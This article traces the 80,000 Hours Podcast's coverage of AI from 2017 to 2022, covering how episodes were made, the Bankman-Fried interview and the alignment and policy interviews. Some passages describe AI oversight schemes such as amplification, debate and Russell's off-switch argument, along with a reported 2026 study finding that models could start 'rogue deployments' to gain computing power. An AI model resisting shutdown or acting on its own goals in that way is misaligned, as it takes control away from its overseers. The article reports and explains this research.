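# The 80,000 Hours Podcast on artificial intelligence, 2017–2022, and its influence on effective altruism

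## What was the 80,000 Hours Podcast, and how were its interviews made?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and act on them. Some give money to charities that prevent malaria. Others campaign against factory farming, or work to lower the risk of pandemics and of disasters caused by artificial intelligence. Many, though far from all, are longtermists, who think that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time.

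80,000 Hours is a nonprofit in the effective altruism movement that has given career advice since 2011. Its name refers to the rough number of working hours in a career, and the philosopher William MacAskill was one of its founders, according to Clearer Thinking, another interview podcast. In its review of 2018, 80,000 Hours (2019) described its intended readers as talented graduates aged 20 to 35. It most wanted them to enter a few "priority paths", including AI policy (how governments and companies should handle AI) and technical research on AI safety.

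The 80,000 Hours Podcast began in June 2017 as one of the organisation's ways of reaching such people. Rob Wiblin hosted most episodes and Keiran Harris produced them. The guests included the philosophers Peter Singer and David Chalmers, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, and the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Paul Christiano. Conversations often lasted three hours or more.

### Origin

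Wiblin said the show was "born primarily out of laziness". 80,000 Hours had settled on five or ten global problems and needed advice for readers who might work on them. People already working on those problems had that advice, so Wiblin kept interviewing them and condensing what they said into articles. He found the condensing laborious and began to publish the recordings instead. He gave this account about four years after the launch, to two students who were starting an EA podcast at Georgetown University. 80,000 Hours later used the recording of that conversation to help launch a second feed, 80k After Hours.

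Harris joined about 14 episodes in. He had been copy-editing for the website and had never made a podcast when Benjamin Todd, then the chief executive, asked him to help Wiblin. By the time of the Georgetown interview, the team had grown to four, with Ben Cordell as audio engineer and Katy Moore in charge of transcripts. The early episodes had bare web pages, and Wiblin recalled being anxious and imitating a radio host. The account he and Harris gave the students therefore describes the show of about 2021 better than the show of 2017.

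### How an episode was made

At the start of each quarter, Wiblin and Harris reviewed which subjects they had neglected or overdone. They then chose guests, which Harris considered by far the most important decision, because an episode could succeed despite dull stretches or technical faults but not with the wrong person. They looked for people with an unusual worldview and a talent for explaining it. They were wary of anything very topical because they wanted most episodes to stay interesting for years. If someone had just published a book, they preferred to wait until the author had appeared on other shows, listen to those interviews, and then record their own.

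Wiblin and Harris prepared heavily for interviews. Harris mentioned five to ten pages of questions that sometimes went unused, and the two tried to ask things the guest had not already answered elsewhere. Guests could read the questions in advance and strike out any they disliked. Wiblin also learned to ask questions that a guest was likely to be able to answer. He said new interviewers tend to write down the questions they most want answered, even when no guest could answer them, such as exactly how to weigh the interests of one species against another.

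Harris wanted a conversation rather than a lecture, so he asked guests to give Wiblin a chance to speak every couple of minutes. Wiblin discouraged notes because people who read from a page start to sound as if they are reading. Some guests needed 10 to 14 hours of recording to produce a two-hour episode. Harris cut almost nothing from the two hours they recorded with Cal Newport, a practised speaker.

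Guests then received a transcript and could remove or re-record whatever they liked. 80,000 Hours treated this as a promise, and records one breach of it in *Our mistakes*, its public list of errors. Staff used to listen to rough cuts on a private feed. In mid-2020 that feed appeared in search results on the app Podcast Addict, and some people downloaded an episode that still contained material the team had agreed to remove. 80,000 Hours apologised to the guest and changed its hosting company.

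Cordell edited the recording first, removing filler words and false starts. Harris then cut unproductive questions and rearranged the rest to put the most engaging section first, even if Wiblin had recorded it three hours into the interview. Moore prepared the transcript with its links, and Wiblin or Harris wrote a blog post to accompany the episode.

Many interviews ended with practical questions about which jobs or research topics the discussion suggested and what 80,000 Hours should tell its readers. Wiblin said this would be a terrible business decision for a show funded by advertising or subscriptions, because very few people can act on advice about one narrow area of policy. Donors funded his show, so he could spend half an hour on such questions even if the audience for them "might be six people". Harris added that the overwhelming majority of people listened for entertainment, but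 he hoped some of them would find a couple of years later that the show had changed what they wanted to work on.

### Why the episodes ran so long

The interviews were long mainly to get guests past what they had said before. Someone who has given the same 60-minute interview on a dozen shows has to say something new in the third hour. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, a listener summarises Wiblin's case from memory and makes the related argument that a short interview covers the basics of an idea and perhaps the main objections, but runs out of time before reaching the replies to those objections, or the replies to the replies.

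Efficiency was another reason to make fewer, longer interviews. Reading a guest's book, finding a date and setting up a microphone took as much work for 20 minutes of conversation as for four hours.

Wiblin's data suggested that listeners tolerated long episodes. The audience between three and a half and four hours in was two-thirds the size of the audience between 30 minutes and one hour, and as many people started long episodes as short ones. This is decent evidence about people who already liked the format, but it leaves out anyone who never listened because of a four-hour running time. Some listeners wrote in to ask for half-hour episodes, but a former guest writing for the economics blog EconLog ranked the interviews among the most in-depth and best prepared in "the world of ideas".

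### Was a collaborative interview too soft?

Wiblin called the format "a very softball interview" and did not think that was a problem. He thought most serious journalism tries to expose the weak points of a guest or an argument. He wanted guests to explain their worldview in full, and he thought people do that only when they feel safe. Guests who know that a remark can be cut later don't have to work out, while speaking, how an opponent might use it. Harris thought guests without that protection would always be too cautious, because a slip could be a disaster while candour might make the interview only 15% better.

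This argument is persuasive for an academic with an unfamiliar idea, but weaker for guests who hold power or answer to an employer. The show's AI guests included people who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. A researcher who can cut anything can also cut whatever the company's press office dislikes, and listeners never learn what was removed. 80,000 Hours also had an interest of its own here, since it was helping people get jobs at those companies.

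Wiblin partly accepted the objection. He said there was good reason to put hard questions to the very powerful, but he suspected that even Joe Biden would reveal more under his rules than under hostile questioning, which trained politicians know how to evade. Yet he also avoided politicians, and he preferred to wait until senior people in large organisations had resigned or retired, because before then they would have to cut anything interesting. The right to cut therefore makes guests more candid only if they are already fairly free to speak, and employees of AI companies have some of that freedom but not all of it.

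When he disagreed with a guest, he objected once, let the guest answer, and moved on, because pressing further usually got the same answer. He knew that some listeners took his silence for agreement. He had never held a proper debate on the show, and put this down partly to "a degree of cowardice".

### The Bankman-Fried interview

Sam Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and said he would give away almost all of his fortune, then tens of billions of dollars. Wiblin recorded an interview with him in February 2022 and released it that April, according to the episode notes from 80,000 Hours (2022). FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud the following year.

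The 80,000 Hours transcript shows a warm conversation. Wiblin introduced Bankman-Fried as the biggest single source of funding committed to EA and longtermist projects, told listeners where to apply for some of it, and mentioned that Bankman-Fried slept on a beanbag at the office and lived with roommates. He also said that some people thought Bankman-Fried would never give the money away. Bankman-Fried suggested checking again in a year and pointed out that Wiblin had known him for a while. Wiblin replied that he had no doubts himself. Bankman-Fried then acknowledged that he liked "nice apartments", and Wiblin did not ask which apartments he meant.

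Readers later objected that the portrayal of the guest as frugal was false. Wiblin replied that he had believed the press reports, that the guest had not contradicted them, and that as far as he could remember nobody had written to correct him. Guests could review their transcripts, but this did not protect against errors that flattered them.

The other failure concerned risk. Wiblin said in the interview that staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for a person spending the money on himself, but "not so crazy" for someone giving it away. He went further in the episode description, where he favoured a 10% chance of $15 billion for charity over a certain $1 billion because the gamble's expected value is $1.5 billion, and called this approach "totally rational". Comparing the options this way means assuming that the fifteenth billion does as much good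 as the first. The gamble does more good in expectation only if the average dollar of the $15 billion does more than two-thirds as much good as the average dollar of the $1 billion.

After the journalist Matt Yglesias criticised the passage, Wiblin wrote in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* (2022) that he would lean towards the certain billion, because so much money would swamp the small fields Bankman-Fried cared about. He regretted not asking how a failed gamble can leave the world worse off than no gamble, for example by stranding people who have built careers on the expected funding.

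In a reply under the same post, he said the description had got through because colleagues rarely checked the substance of what he and Harris wrote to accompany an episode. They did argue at length over articles such as the organisation's guide to AI risk. He added that interviews had never set out the staff's considered views, and that making the show as polished as the articles would cut its output by more than half. An episode on AI is therefore good evidence of what a guest thought and what listeners heard, but rather poor evidence of 80,000 Hours' own position.

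80,000 Hours wrote on its mistakes page that it should not have featured Bankman-Fried so prominently, and called this "a mistake we deeply regret". It said it had new procedures for vetting stories like his. It also regretted parts of how it handled the episode, which it left online with a warning.

A hostile interviewer would probably not have uncovered the fraud either. But the collaborative method depends on choosing a trustworthy guest, and in this case no later step in production checked that choice.

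### The charge of elitism

Harris thought the most serious criticism of the show was that it was too elitist. A listener might hear for three hours that AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend) may be among the world's most important problems, know that she will never do that research, and wonder whether she has a place in the movement. In the Georgetown interview, the producers said they responded partly by covering many different problems and talking openly about mental health, as in a very popular episode with their colleague Howie Lempel. Wiblin also reminded listeners that they were hearing people at the height of their careers talk about their best subject, after an editor had removed the stumbles.

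Some of the podcast's selectiveness was deliberate. In 2018, 80,000 Hours judged that the podcast was at the right level for what it called "tier 1" applicants for its one-to-one advice. Its example of a typical tier 1 applicant was a computer science graduate of a global top-20 university who had read its material on AI safety.

### How many people listened

The show gained 4,600 net new subscribers in 2017, when it ran for only half the year, and 10,500 in 2018. Both figures are probably a few per cent too high because they use the highest count recorded each year. Between 2017 and 2018, downloads or plays rose from 87,600 to 517,100, and mean episode length rose from 1.61 to 1.97 hours.

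In 2018, people listened to the podcast for far less than the roughly 1.02 million hours it would have totaled if every download had been played in full (517,100 downloads × 1.97 hours). Podcast apps download episodes that nobody plays, bots download them too, and a listener who stops after a few seconds counts the same as one who finishes the episode.

Later estimates of actual listening, which 80,000 Hours (2025) published for all its podcast feeds together, give an idea of the gap.

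| Year | Interviews on the main feed | Subscribers to the original feed | Estimated listening hours, all feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 32,369 | 128,881 |
| 2021 | 29 | 41,190 | 195,902 |
| 2022 | 33 | 60,738 | 275,194 |

The ceiling for 2018 is nearly eight times the estimate for 2020, although the show had more than twice as many subscribers in 2020. Listening that year came to about four hours per subscriber. At the same rate, the 15,000 subscribers of late 2018 would account for some 60,000 hours, or 6% of the ceiling. This is a rough guess, since the two subscriber counts may not be comparable. Most of the 517,100 were probably downloads that no one played. Abandoned episodes can't explain so wide a gap, because the average listener who started an episode in 2018 heard over half of it.

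The evidence for growth after 2020 is stronger. In its review of 2021 and 2022, 80,000 Hours reported that listening time in 2022 was twice that in 2020, and the table gives a ratio of 2.1. Some of the increase may have come from the extra feeds the team launched in those years. By 2022 the podcasts accounted for about 62% of the 445,955 hours people spent on the organisation's content, compared with 27% for its website.

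## What did the AI episodes of 2017 to 2019 tell listeners?

Wiblin used the early AI interviews to explain why advanced AI might be dangerous and to steer listeners towards jobs where they could help reduce the danger. Career advice took up half of some recordings and most of others. He began with AI policy, a field so new that even his guests struggled to say what it involved.

### Brundage and the shortage of policy researchers

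In June 2017, Wiblin (2017) interviewed Miles Brundage in *#1*, an episode whose title referred to "the world's desperate need for AI strategists and policy experts". Brundage had worked on energy policy in Washington and was then a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He worried that even if technical researchers found out how to make AI safe, developers might ignore them. Companies or countries competing to build a powerful system would each have a reason to skimp on precautions that slowed them down.

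Asking developers to act against their own interests seemed hopeless to Brundage, so he sketched an exchange. Developers would get access to the latest breakthroughs or computing power only if they accepted safety monitoring and followed agreed practices, which would give those who wanted to stay at the frontier a reason to take part. He stressed that this was an illustration and that nobody had worked out the details. He thought some coordination was possible because a small number of organisations held most of the talent and computing power. He also expected coordination to become easier if safety measures required little sacrifice from developers.

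Despite the "desperate need" for people, there were hardly any vacancies. Wiblin said he often met very able people who wanted to work on AI policy and didn't know where to send them. Brundage expected the field to grow, and told them to look in neighbouring fields and wait. He recalled that a few years earlier the same worry about jobs had put graduate students off technical AI safety, shortly before the big laboratories started hiring for it. The field lacked both people who could turn broad principles into specific proposals and employers to pay them. It did grow, at least in the short run, and by July 2019 the 80,000 Hours job board listed 70 openings in AI strategy and governance.

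### Dafoe on arms races and open questions

Allan Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI, a group of almost a dozen people within the same Oxford institute. In *#31*, Wiblin and Harris (2018) asked him about an AI arms race, and he said that talking about one could help start it. A government that thinks its rival regards AI as strategic has to prepare for what the rival may do, even if the government itself doubts that AI is important.

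Dafoe's example was Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. News agencies spread it widely, and national security analysts took it seriously. Putin had made the remark, apparently off the cuff, while giving Russian students feedback on their science projects. According to Dafoe, Putin had also said that Russia would share its AI with the world because a race would be dangerous, but that statement got much less attention.

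Dafoe expected AI to be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Countries could do without nuclear energy, but AI seemed likely to transform every part of the economy, so they had a far greater incentive to develop it. Inspectors can also watch the stages of the nuclear fuel cycle that a country needs for a bomb, whereas a capable AI system built for one task may be easy to turn to a dangerous one.

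For listeners who thought superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) was remote or imaginary, he argued from the technology of 2017 alone. He said that with more data, sensors and computing power, but no new ideas, it could cause mass unemployment. A few companies could come to dominate whole industries, and their governments would then protect them as national champions. A dictator could use the technology to watch everyone and to replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. It might even locate most of the submarines that nuclear powers rely on to retaliate after an attack. This was a good way to argue with sceptics because it didn't require predicting when machines would match people.

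Dafoe also cited a survey he had helped to run, in which published AI researchers gave, on average, about a 10% chance that machines would be better than humans at every task within 10 years, and a 30% chance within 25. He warned that experts at building AI may be poor at forecasting it, but thought those odds high enough to act on. He also explained why a breakthrough might spread suddenly. He estimated that training a system took up to 100 million times as much computing power as running it, so whoever trained the first generally intelligent system could use the same hardware to run perhaps 10 million copies.

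His research agenda had three parts. The first covered how fast the technology was improving, what strategic properties it had and how difficult safety would be. The second, on politics, covered how companies, governments and the public would pursue their interests. The third covered what institutions people should build if they managed to cooperate. Within these he wanted case studies of the failed plan for international control of nuclear weapons after 1945, economic models of races, better forecasts, public opinion research and designs for new institutions.

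Wiblin remarked that he and Dafoe had said a lot about problems and little about solutions. Dafoe replied that his group had ideas but had been too busy building the field to write them up, so listeners had to take his word for it. By 2025 Dafoe was Director of Frontier Safety and Governance at Google DeepMind, according to the notes to Cognitive Revolution's *Agency over AI?*.

### Toner on China

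Helen Toner shared the doubts about arms races and took them to Washington. After nine months in Beijing studying Chinese AI, she helped found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University with a $55 million grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Wiblin and Harris (2019) disclosed at the start of *#61* that the centre's biggest donor also funded 80,000 Hours.

Toner had just testified to a congressional commission on the risks of dealing with China. She told its members that a country could not keep AI inside its borders as it could a rocket, because researchers published almost everything they found and companies gave away the software they used to build their models. She suggested testing any policy proposal by replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" and seeing whether it still made sense. She expected export controls on research, or tighter immigration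 rules, to mostly lead good researchers to work elsewhere.

She also thought people worried too much about autonomous weapons. The machine learning systems of 2019 were brittle and easy to fool, so they were badly suited to battlefields, where enemies would try to mislead them. She compared AI to electricity, which mattered far more for how it changed every army's communications, transport and supply than as a weapon. Asking who would "get" AI first therefore seemed to her a bit like asking who would get electricity first.

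Wiblin saw that this comparison also counted against working on AI policy, and asked whether a group of analysts in the late 19th century could have done anything useful about the security implications of electricity. Toner said she hadn't thought about it as much as she would have liked, but suggested that they might have foreseen the effects of faster communication between commanders and their units. That would be a modest achievement for a career, and none of the policy interviews of these years gave a better answer.

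Later events went against Toner's view on China. From October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, which are easier to control than the spread of ideas. When Toner returned to the show in November 2025, Wiblin wrote in his summary that the United States was racing to develop superintelligence ahead of China, and he quoted her as saying that the two governments were "barely talking at all".

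### Leike on learning from human feedback

The technical interviews dealt with AI alignment. In episode *#23* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Jan Leike, then a research scientist at DeepMind, explained why it is hard to tell a machine what you want. If someone gives a powerful system an objective that is easy to write down but slightly wrong, the system pursues it very effectively and produces what the person specified instead of what they wanted.

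Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI had tried a way around this by training a small simulated robot to do a backflip. A good backflip is difficult to define with a formula but easy to recognise, so a person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. A second program learned to predict those choices and turned them into a numerical reward. The robot then learned by trial and error to earn as much reward as it could.

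The method depended on people continuing to give feedback while the robot learned. If they stopped, the robot began to make movements unlike any they had judged. The reward program kept scoring these movements without signalling any uncertainty, and the robot learned strange behaviour that nobody intended. Leike called the work a small step, but it became commercially important when OpenAI used the same approach, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, to turn language models into ChatGPT. When Paul Christiano, one of Leike's co-authors, appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, the host credited him with leading the invention of the approach.

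### Christiano's proposal

Wiblin's interview with Christiano, then at OpenAI, was the show's longest up to that point. Harris liked the first session so much that they recorded another 90 minutes. In the notes to a later rebroadcast, 80,000 Hours (2018) called the interview the top resource for people who wanted to understand how to influence AI development.

Christiano said competitive pressure was "in some sense" the only reason there was a problem, because without it everyone could go slowly and be careful. He gave a 15% chance that machines would make human labour obsolete within 10 years and a 35% chance within 20, and said he was very uncertain about both. He thought most people would find these odds extremely aggressive, and they were somewhat higher than those in Dafoe's survey.

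His technical proposal started from a limit of human feedback. A person can judge a backflip. She can't judge a design for a particle accelerator that rests on physics she doesn't understand. If she approves it blindly she takes a risk, and if she always refuses she gives up much of what AI could do. Christiano wanted overseers who could stay ahead of the systems they were training, and he proposed to build them out of the systems themselves. The method, iterated distillation and amplification, works like this:

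1. A person trains a weak model on tasks that she can judge unaided.
2. She takes a harder question and splits it into easier parts. Several copies of the model work on the parts, and she combines their answers. This is amplification: the group can do more than either the person or the model alone.
3. Developers train a new model to do by itself, and quickly, what the whole group did slowly. This is distillation.
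4. The new model replaces the old one as the person's assistant, and the cycle starts again with harder questions.

A critical post, *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, writes the cycle as A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])), where H is the person and A[n] is the model after n rounds. A friendlier summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, compares the method to AlphaGo Zero, which used its current neural network to search through possible moves in Go and then trained the network to reach the results of the search directly.

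In the interview, Christiano described the training step in terms of reward. The group scores what the new model does, and the developers adjust the model slightly so that it scores better. Wiblin asked how a person and some weaker AIs could be smarter than the AI they are trying to train. Christiano answered that the gap in any one round is tiny. He compared the group to 20 people overseeing one person who is very slightly cleverer than each of them. The 20 have more time between them and can divide the checking.

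Some researchers thought this assumed what it had to prove, because anyone who knew how to organise 20 AIs into a group that was smarter than its members and still aligned would already have solved the alignment problem. Christiano admitted that it was an open question whether the group could do its job. His answer makes the scheme plausible for a single round, but small losses of alignment could add up over many rounds.

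Other critics doubted that any amount of good behaviour in training could show how a model would behave elsewhere. Christiano suggested that the overseers could design situations to make the model misbehave, or use interpretability research to examine what its neural network was computing. He saw no fundamental reason why this should fail, but agreed that it looked really hard.

He also described debate, a related idea from OpenAI in which two AI systems argue over a proposal and a person decides who won. The hope is that a judge who could never have found the answer can still tell which side's objections hold up. Christiano's main worry was that debate might favour answers that are easy to defend over true ones. He proposed testing this with people by having two physicists, one of them trying to mislead, argue about an experiment before a clever judge who knows no calculus. He expected that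 debate and amplification would either both work or both fail.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought that no training method, however clever, could make systems like those of 2018 safe. Christiano thought success was somewhat more likely than not. AI companies have kept the idea of using AI to help people judge other AI, but the full cycle never became a standard way to train a model.

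### The AI companies

The podcast discussed company strategy from the start. In the first episode, Brundage said that policy researchers could do useful work inside DeepMind or OpenAI, where they would see new problems as they arose. In episode 3 (2017), Wiblin asked Dario Amodei about his own research and the plans of his employer, OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit.

Brundage, who had by then taken his own advice, returned for episode 54 in March 2019 with two OpenAI colleagues, Jack Clark and Amanda Askell, to discuss how AI researchers should publish work that others might misuse. A month earlier OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of text in fairly convincing prose. OpenAI released only a much smaller version, saying that people might use the full model to produce fake news or spam, or to impersonate others online.

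The decision to hold back the full GPT-2 model divided researchers. A company can't recall a model once people have copied it, so withholding it leaves the company free to decide later. Withholding GPT-2 also let OpenAI practise before a mistake would matter much. But outsiders could hardly check the claims of danger without the model, and a capable team could build its own. As Toner had pointed out about open research, restrictions are hard to keep up when most of the field doesn't accept the reason for them. OpenAI published the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. It later withheld the weights of GPT-3 and GPT-4, for commercial reasons as well as safety.

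Wiblin's questions to employees of these companies could be very friendly, in keeping with his collaborative method. He asked Leike whether his colleagues were "insanely smart" and whether DeepMind was a fun place to work. Leike also told listeners not to worry much about doing research that made AI more capable, and to focus on building skills. Critics within effective altruism later objected that safety staff had helped the companies ship products, and human feedback is their best example. Leike was mainly giving early-career advice, but the objection deserved a longer discussion than it got. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, a rival to OpenAI. Leike became OpenAI's head of alignment in 2021 and later co-led its Superalignment project, as 80,000 Hours noted when he returned to the show.

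### The written guides

Two of the interviews came with written guides. Brundage had put together a detailed guide to careers in AI policy and strategy, and Wiblin used the first episode to ask what he still wanted to know after reading it. 80,000 Hours interviewed Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler in 2018 for episode 47 and published a guide to machine learning engineering with them. Olsson had left a PhD in computational neuroscience to become a research engineer at Google Brain. Ziegler had dropped out of a machine learning PhD at Stanford and joined OpenAI.

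The interviews of these years together described the two routes roughly as follows.

| | AI policy | Machine learning engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it suits | People with a technical or social science background who are willing to learn the other side | Strong programmers who like building things |
| What to study | Ideally computer science or maths together with politics or economics; a graduate degree helps | Machine learning and the maths beneath it; a PhD is not strictly necessary |
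| How to start | Read the literature, go to conferences, write to researchers and take on one well-defined project | Work through online tutorials, then rebuild the models in recent papers |
| How long it takes | No fixed time; Dafoe thought people from other fields could retool within a year | About six weeks of preparation in Ziegler's case |
| Where to apply | Research institutes in Oxford and Cambridge, AI companies, Congress and think tanks | OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind |

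Brundage advised people with scientific training who wanted to enter American policy to consider the fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which place scientists in Congress and federal agencies. Otherwise he was reluctant to name a best job, because the field was changing so quickly that some of the organisations he recommended had not existed a year earlier.

The engineering route appealed because it was fast. Ziegler prepared for about six weeks, whereas his PhD might have taken six years, and he thought many others could do the same. His own case is weak evidence for that, because he had already started a machine learning PhD at Stanford, which put him well ahead of most programmers. He went on to help apply human feedback to language models at OpenAI.

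Leike described the slower route to becoming a research scientist. He advised getting a degree in computer science and mathematics, taking hard courses rather than easy ones, and publishing at least one paper before applying for a PhD. He would choose a supervisor with plenty of time over a famous one. He said that people who tried independent safety research early on tended not to succeed.

Leike and Amodei disagreed about how to tell whether someone was suited to research. By Leike's account, Amodei had told listeners to take some recent papers, implement the models quickly and see whether they enjoyed it. Leike thought this tested engineering more than research. He looked for people who couldn't stop thinking about unanswered questions and could explain a new idea clearly. Amodei's test suited engineering jobs and Leike's suited research jobs, and people who passed only Amodei's could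 use the engineering guide.

Each guide explained how to enter one of the organisation's priority paths, and the interviews let listeners hear from people who had done so. In the introduction to the Christiano episode in October 2018, Wiblin announced an article that listed and explained all ten paths for readers to consider, and called it probably the organisation's most important article of the year. When Wiblin asked Leike whether listeners might do better to earn money and donate it to AI safety, Leike replied that the field was much shorter of people than of funds.

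Much of the advice assumed that listeners had time to train. In May 2026, Qureshi introduced an interview with Benjamin Todd about his new careers book by saying that the hours left in a career matter more than ever because AI is advancing so rapidly. On that view, a six-year PhD is much harder to recommend than it was in 2018.

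## How did the AI coverage change from 2020 to 2022?

AI took up about the same share of the podcast in 2022 as in 2017. The table covers the numbered interviews in 80,000 Hours' online archive, grouped by year of first release. It leaves out rebroadcasts, audio articles and unnumbered bonus episodes. An interview counts as an AI episode if AI was one of its main subjects.

| Year | Numbered interviews | On AI | Share | Guests on AI |
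|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 16 | 2 | 13% | Brundage; Amodei |
| 2018 | 34 | 5 | 15% | Leike; Dafoe; Grace; Christiano; Olsson and Ziegler |
| 2019 | 17 | 3 | 18% | Brundage, Clark and Askell; Kohli; Toner |
| 2020 | 22 | 4 | 18% | Ding; Hernandez; Russell; Garfinkel |
| 2021 | 30 | 5 | 17% | Cotra; Christian; Olah (twice); Karnofsky |
| 2022 | 24 | 3 | 13% | DasSarma; Tegmark; Ngo |

Only two of the 21 numbered interviews in 2022 before ChatGPT's release were about AI. Some classifications are arguable. Christiano's second interview, in 2019, was partly about growth in computing power, and counting it would raise AI's share of that year's interviews to 24%. The organisation's own interview totals for 2020 and 2021 are within two of the table's, but its total for 2022 is 33, nine more than the table's, probably because it includes interviews without an episode number. Neither counting Christiano's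 interview nor using the organisation's totals produces a rising trend, unless several of those nine interviews were about AI.

About four years into the show, in the Georgetown conversation that 80,000 Hours later released, Wiblin said people might suspect him of covering AI disproportionately, but that the list of episodes made it "maybe surprising that we haven't covered it more". He thought he had possibly covered pandemics too much. In 2020 the show ran four numbered interviews on infectious disease, the same number as on AI, and two unnumbered ones about the coronavirus. Harris hoped their quarterly reviews would keep them from unexpectedly finding that 80% of a year's episodes had been on AI.

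The podcast showed this restraint even though 80,000 Hours has considered AI the world's most pressing problem since 2016. Wiblin thought that a wide range of subjects drew in people who might then get interested in other problems, and that a narrow show would become repetitive. Harris wanted to teach a way of thinking. Listeners who heard it applied to social media and criminal justice could use it on other problems, even if 80,000 Hours turned out to have chosen the wrong ones.

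The policy changed in 2025, when 80,000 Hours decided to focus its proactive effort on helping the world get safely through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. By the end of that year the podcast team expected about 80% of episodes to be on AI, the share Harris had hoped to avoid. 80,000 Hours used to describe the show as conversations about "the world's most pressing problems", a description still on its feed in one podcast directory, but its site now describes the show as "the most important conversations about artificial intelligence".

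### Forecasting AI progress

Most AI guests before 2020 spent much of their time discussing how to enter the field, whereas several later guests tried to work out how fast AI was improving and when it might transform the world.

The show had already covered forecasting. Wiblin had interviewed Philip Tetlock in 2017 and 2019 about learning to make accurate predictions. In 2018 he spoke to Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers that Dafoe had cited. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, the researchers expected AI to be better than people at driving trucks by 2027, at writing bestsellers by 2049 and at surgery by 2053. Grace treated such guesses as only weak evidence and thought there might be much better methods.

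In episode 78, in May 2020, Danny Hernandez of OpenAI told Arden Koehler, a researcher at 80,000 Hours, about two measurements his team had made. According to 80,000 Hours's summary, companies were using about 300,000 times as much computation to train the largest AI systems as in 2012, and better algorithms had made systems 25 times as efficient at the same tasks.

OpenAI had published a doubling time of 3.4 months for the computation. At that rate, a 300,000-fold increase (about 18.2 doublings) takes 62 months, or a little over five years. If computation had doubled every two years, the usual rate for Moore's law, it would have grown about sixfold in that time. Companies achieved the rest of the growth mostly by buying more chips and running them together for longer.

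Multiplying the two results gives a 7.5-million-fold gain in effective computation, but the efficiency figure measures how much less computation researchers needed to match an image classifier from 2012, and the gain may be different for other tasks. The 3.4-month doubling also didn't last. It implies growth of about 11.5 times a year, whereas the research group Epoch AI later estimated 4 to 5 times a year for the largest models. Over five years, the first rate gives 200,000-fold growth and the second about 2,000-fold. Anyone who extended Hernandez's trend would have greatly overestimated the computation, but would have been right that it would keep growing very fast.

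Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to put a date on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She came on the show in January 2021, for an interview that was also about how a foundation should divide its money between causes. Her method had two steps:

1. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, using biology for comparison. Her low estimate was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. Her high estimate was all the computation that nervous systems performed over the course of evolution.
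2. She projected when somebody would be able to afford that much, allowing for cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report gave roughly even odds of transformative AI by 2050. Its low and high estimates of the computation needed to train such a system are about 17 orders of magnitude apart, so the date depends heavily on how she weighted them, which was largely a matter of judgment. In August 2022 she moved the date up to about 2040.

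Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy, drew on her work for his series of essays on "the most important century". In episode 109 (August 2021), he began with economic growth. According to the notes from 80,000 Hours, the world economy grew by less than 0.1% a year for the first 99% of human history and has grown by over 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution. If it kept growing at 2% for another 10,000 years, it would become 1.02^10,000 ≈ 10^86 times as large. Our galaxy has perhaps 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support many economies the size of today's. Either growth slows down, which makes this a very brief period of rapid change, or civilisation soon becomes something we would hardly recognise.

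The arithmetic seems sound, but it leaves the date open by thousands of years. Karnofsky needed forecasts like Cotra's to support the claim about *this* century. In the essays, he gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060.

AI has not yet transformed the economy in Cotra's sense, so nobody can score these forecasts. But the evidence of 2025 and 2026 favours the earlier ones, and Cotra's original median of 2050 now looks too late. By 2025, 80,000 Hours thought transformative AI was more likely to arrive soon than it had before, and had published the case that AGI could be here by 2030. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported on four leading AI companies in a study Cotra helped to lead. According to 80,000 Hours, the study found that models at all four could already start small "rogue deployments" to pursue goals of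 their own, such as getting more computing power.

### Russell's case and Garfinkel's objections

In the summer of 2020 the show released two interviews, 17 days apart, about whether the case for worrying about AI was sound. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the most popular AI textbook, argued that the field's basic design for AI was wrong. Like Leike, he worried about machines that pursue a fixed objective even when it leaves out something people care about. His example was YouTube's recommendation system, which was designed to maximise viewing time and reportedly pushed users towards extreme politics to keep them watching. Later studies suggested that extreme videos mostly reached people who already held such views, so the example is weaker than it seemed.

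Russell's remedy, in his book *Human Compatible*, is a machine that tries to satisfy people's preferences but is unsure what they are and has to learn them from people's behavior. Such a machine has a reason to let its owner switch it off. Suppose it is considering an action that is worth +10 to the owner with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the machine lets the owner decide, the owner allows the action only if it is good, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. This works only if the owner can tell whether the action is good, and the machine has less reason to defer as it becomes more certain of the owner's preferences.

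Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had caused a stir with his 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel, 2018). *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), an episode in which Howie Lempel interviewed him, built on that talk. Garfinkel challenged the arguments in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays, which had helped direct millions of dollars and many careers.

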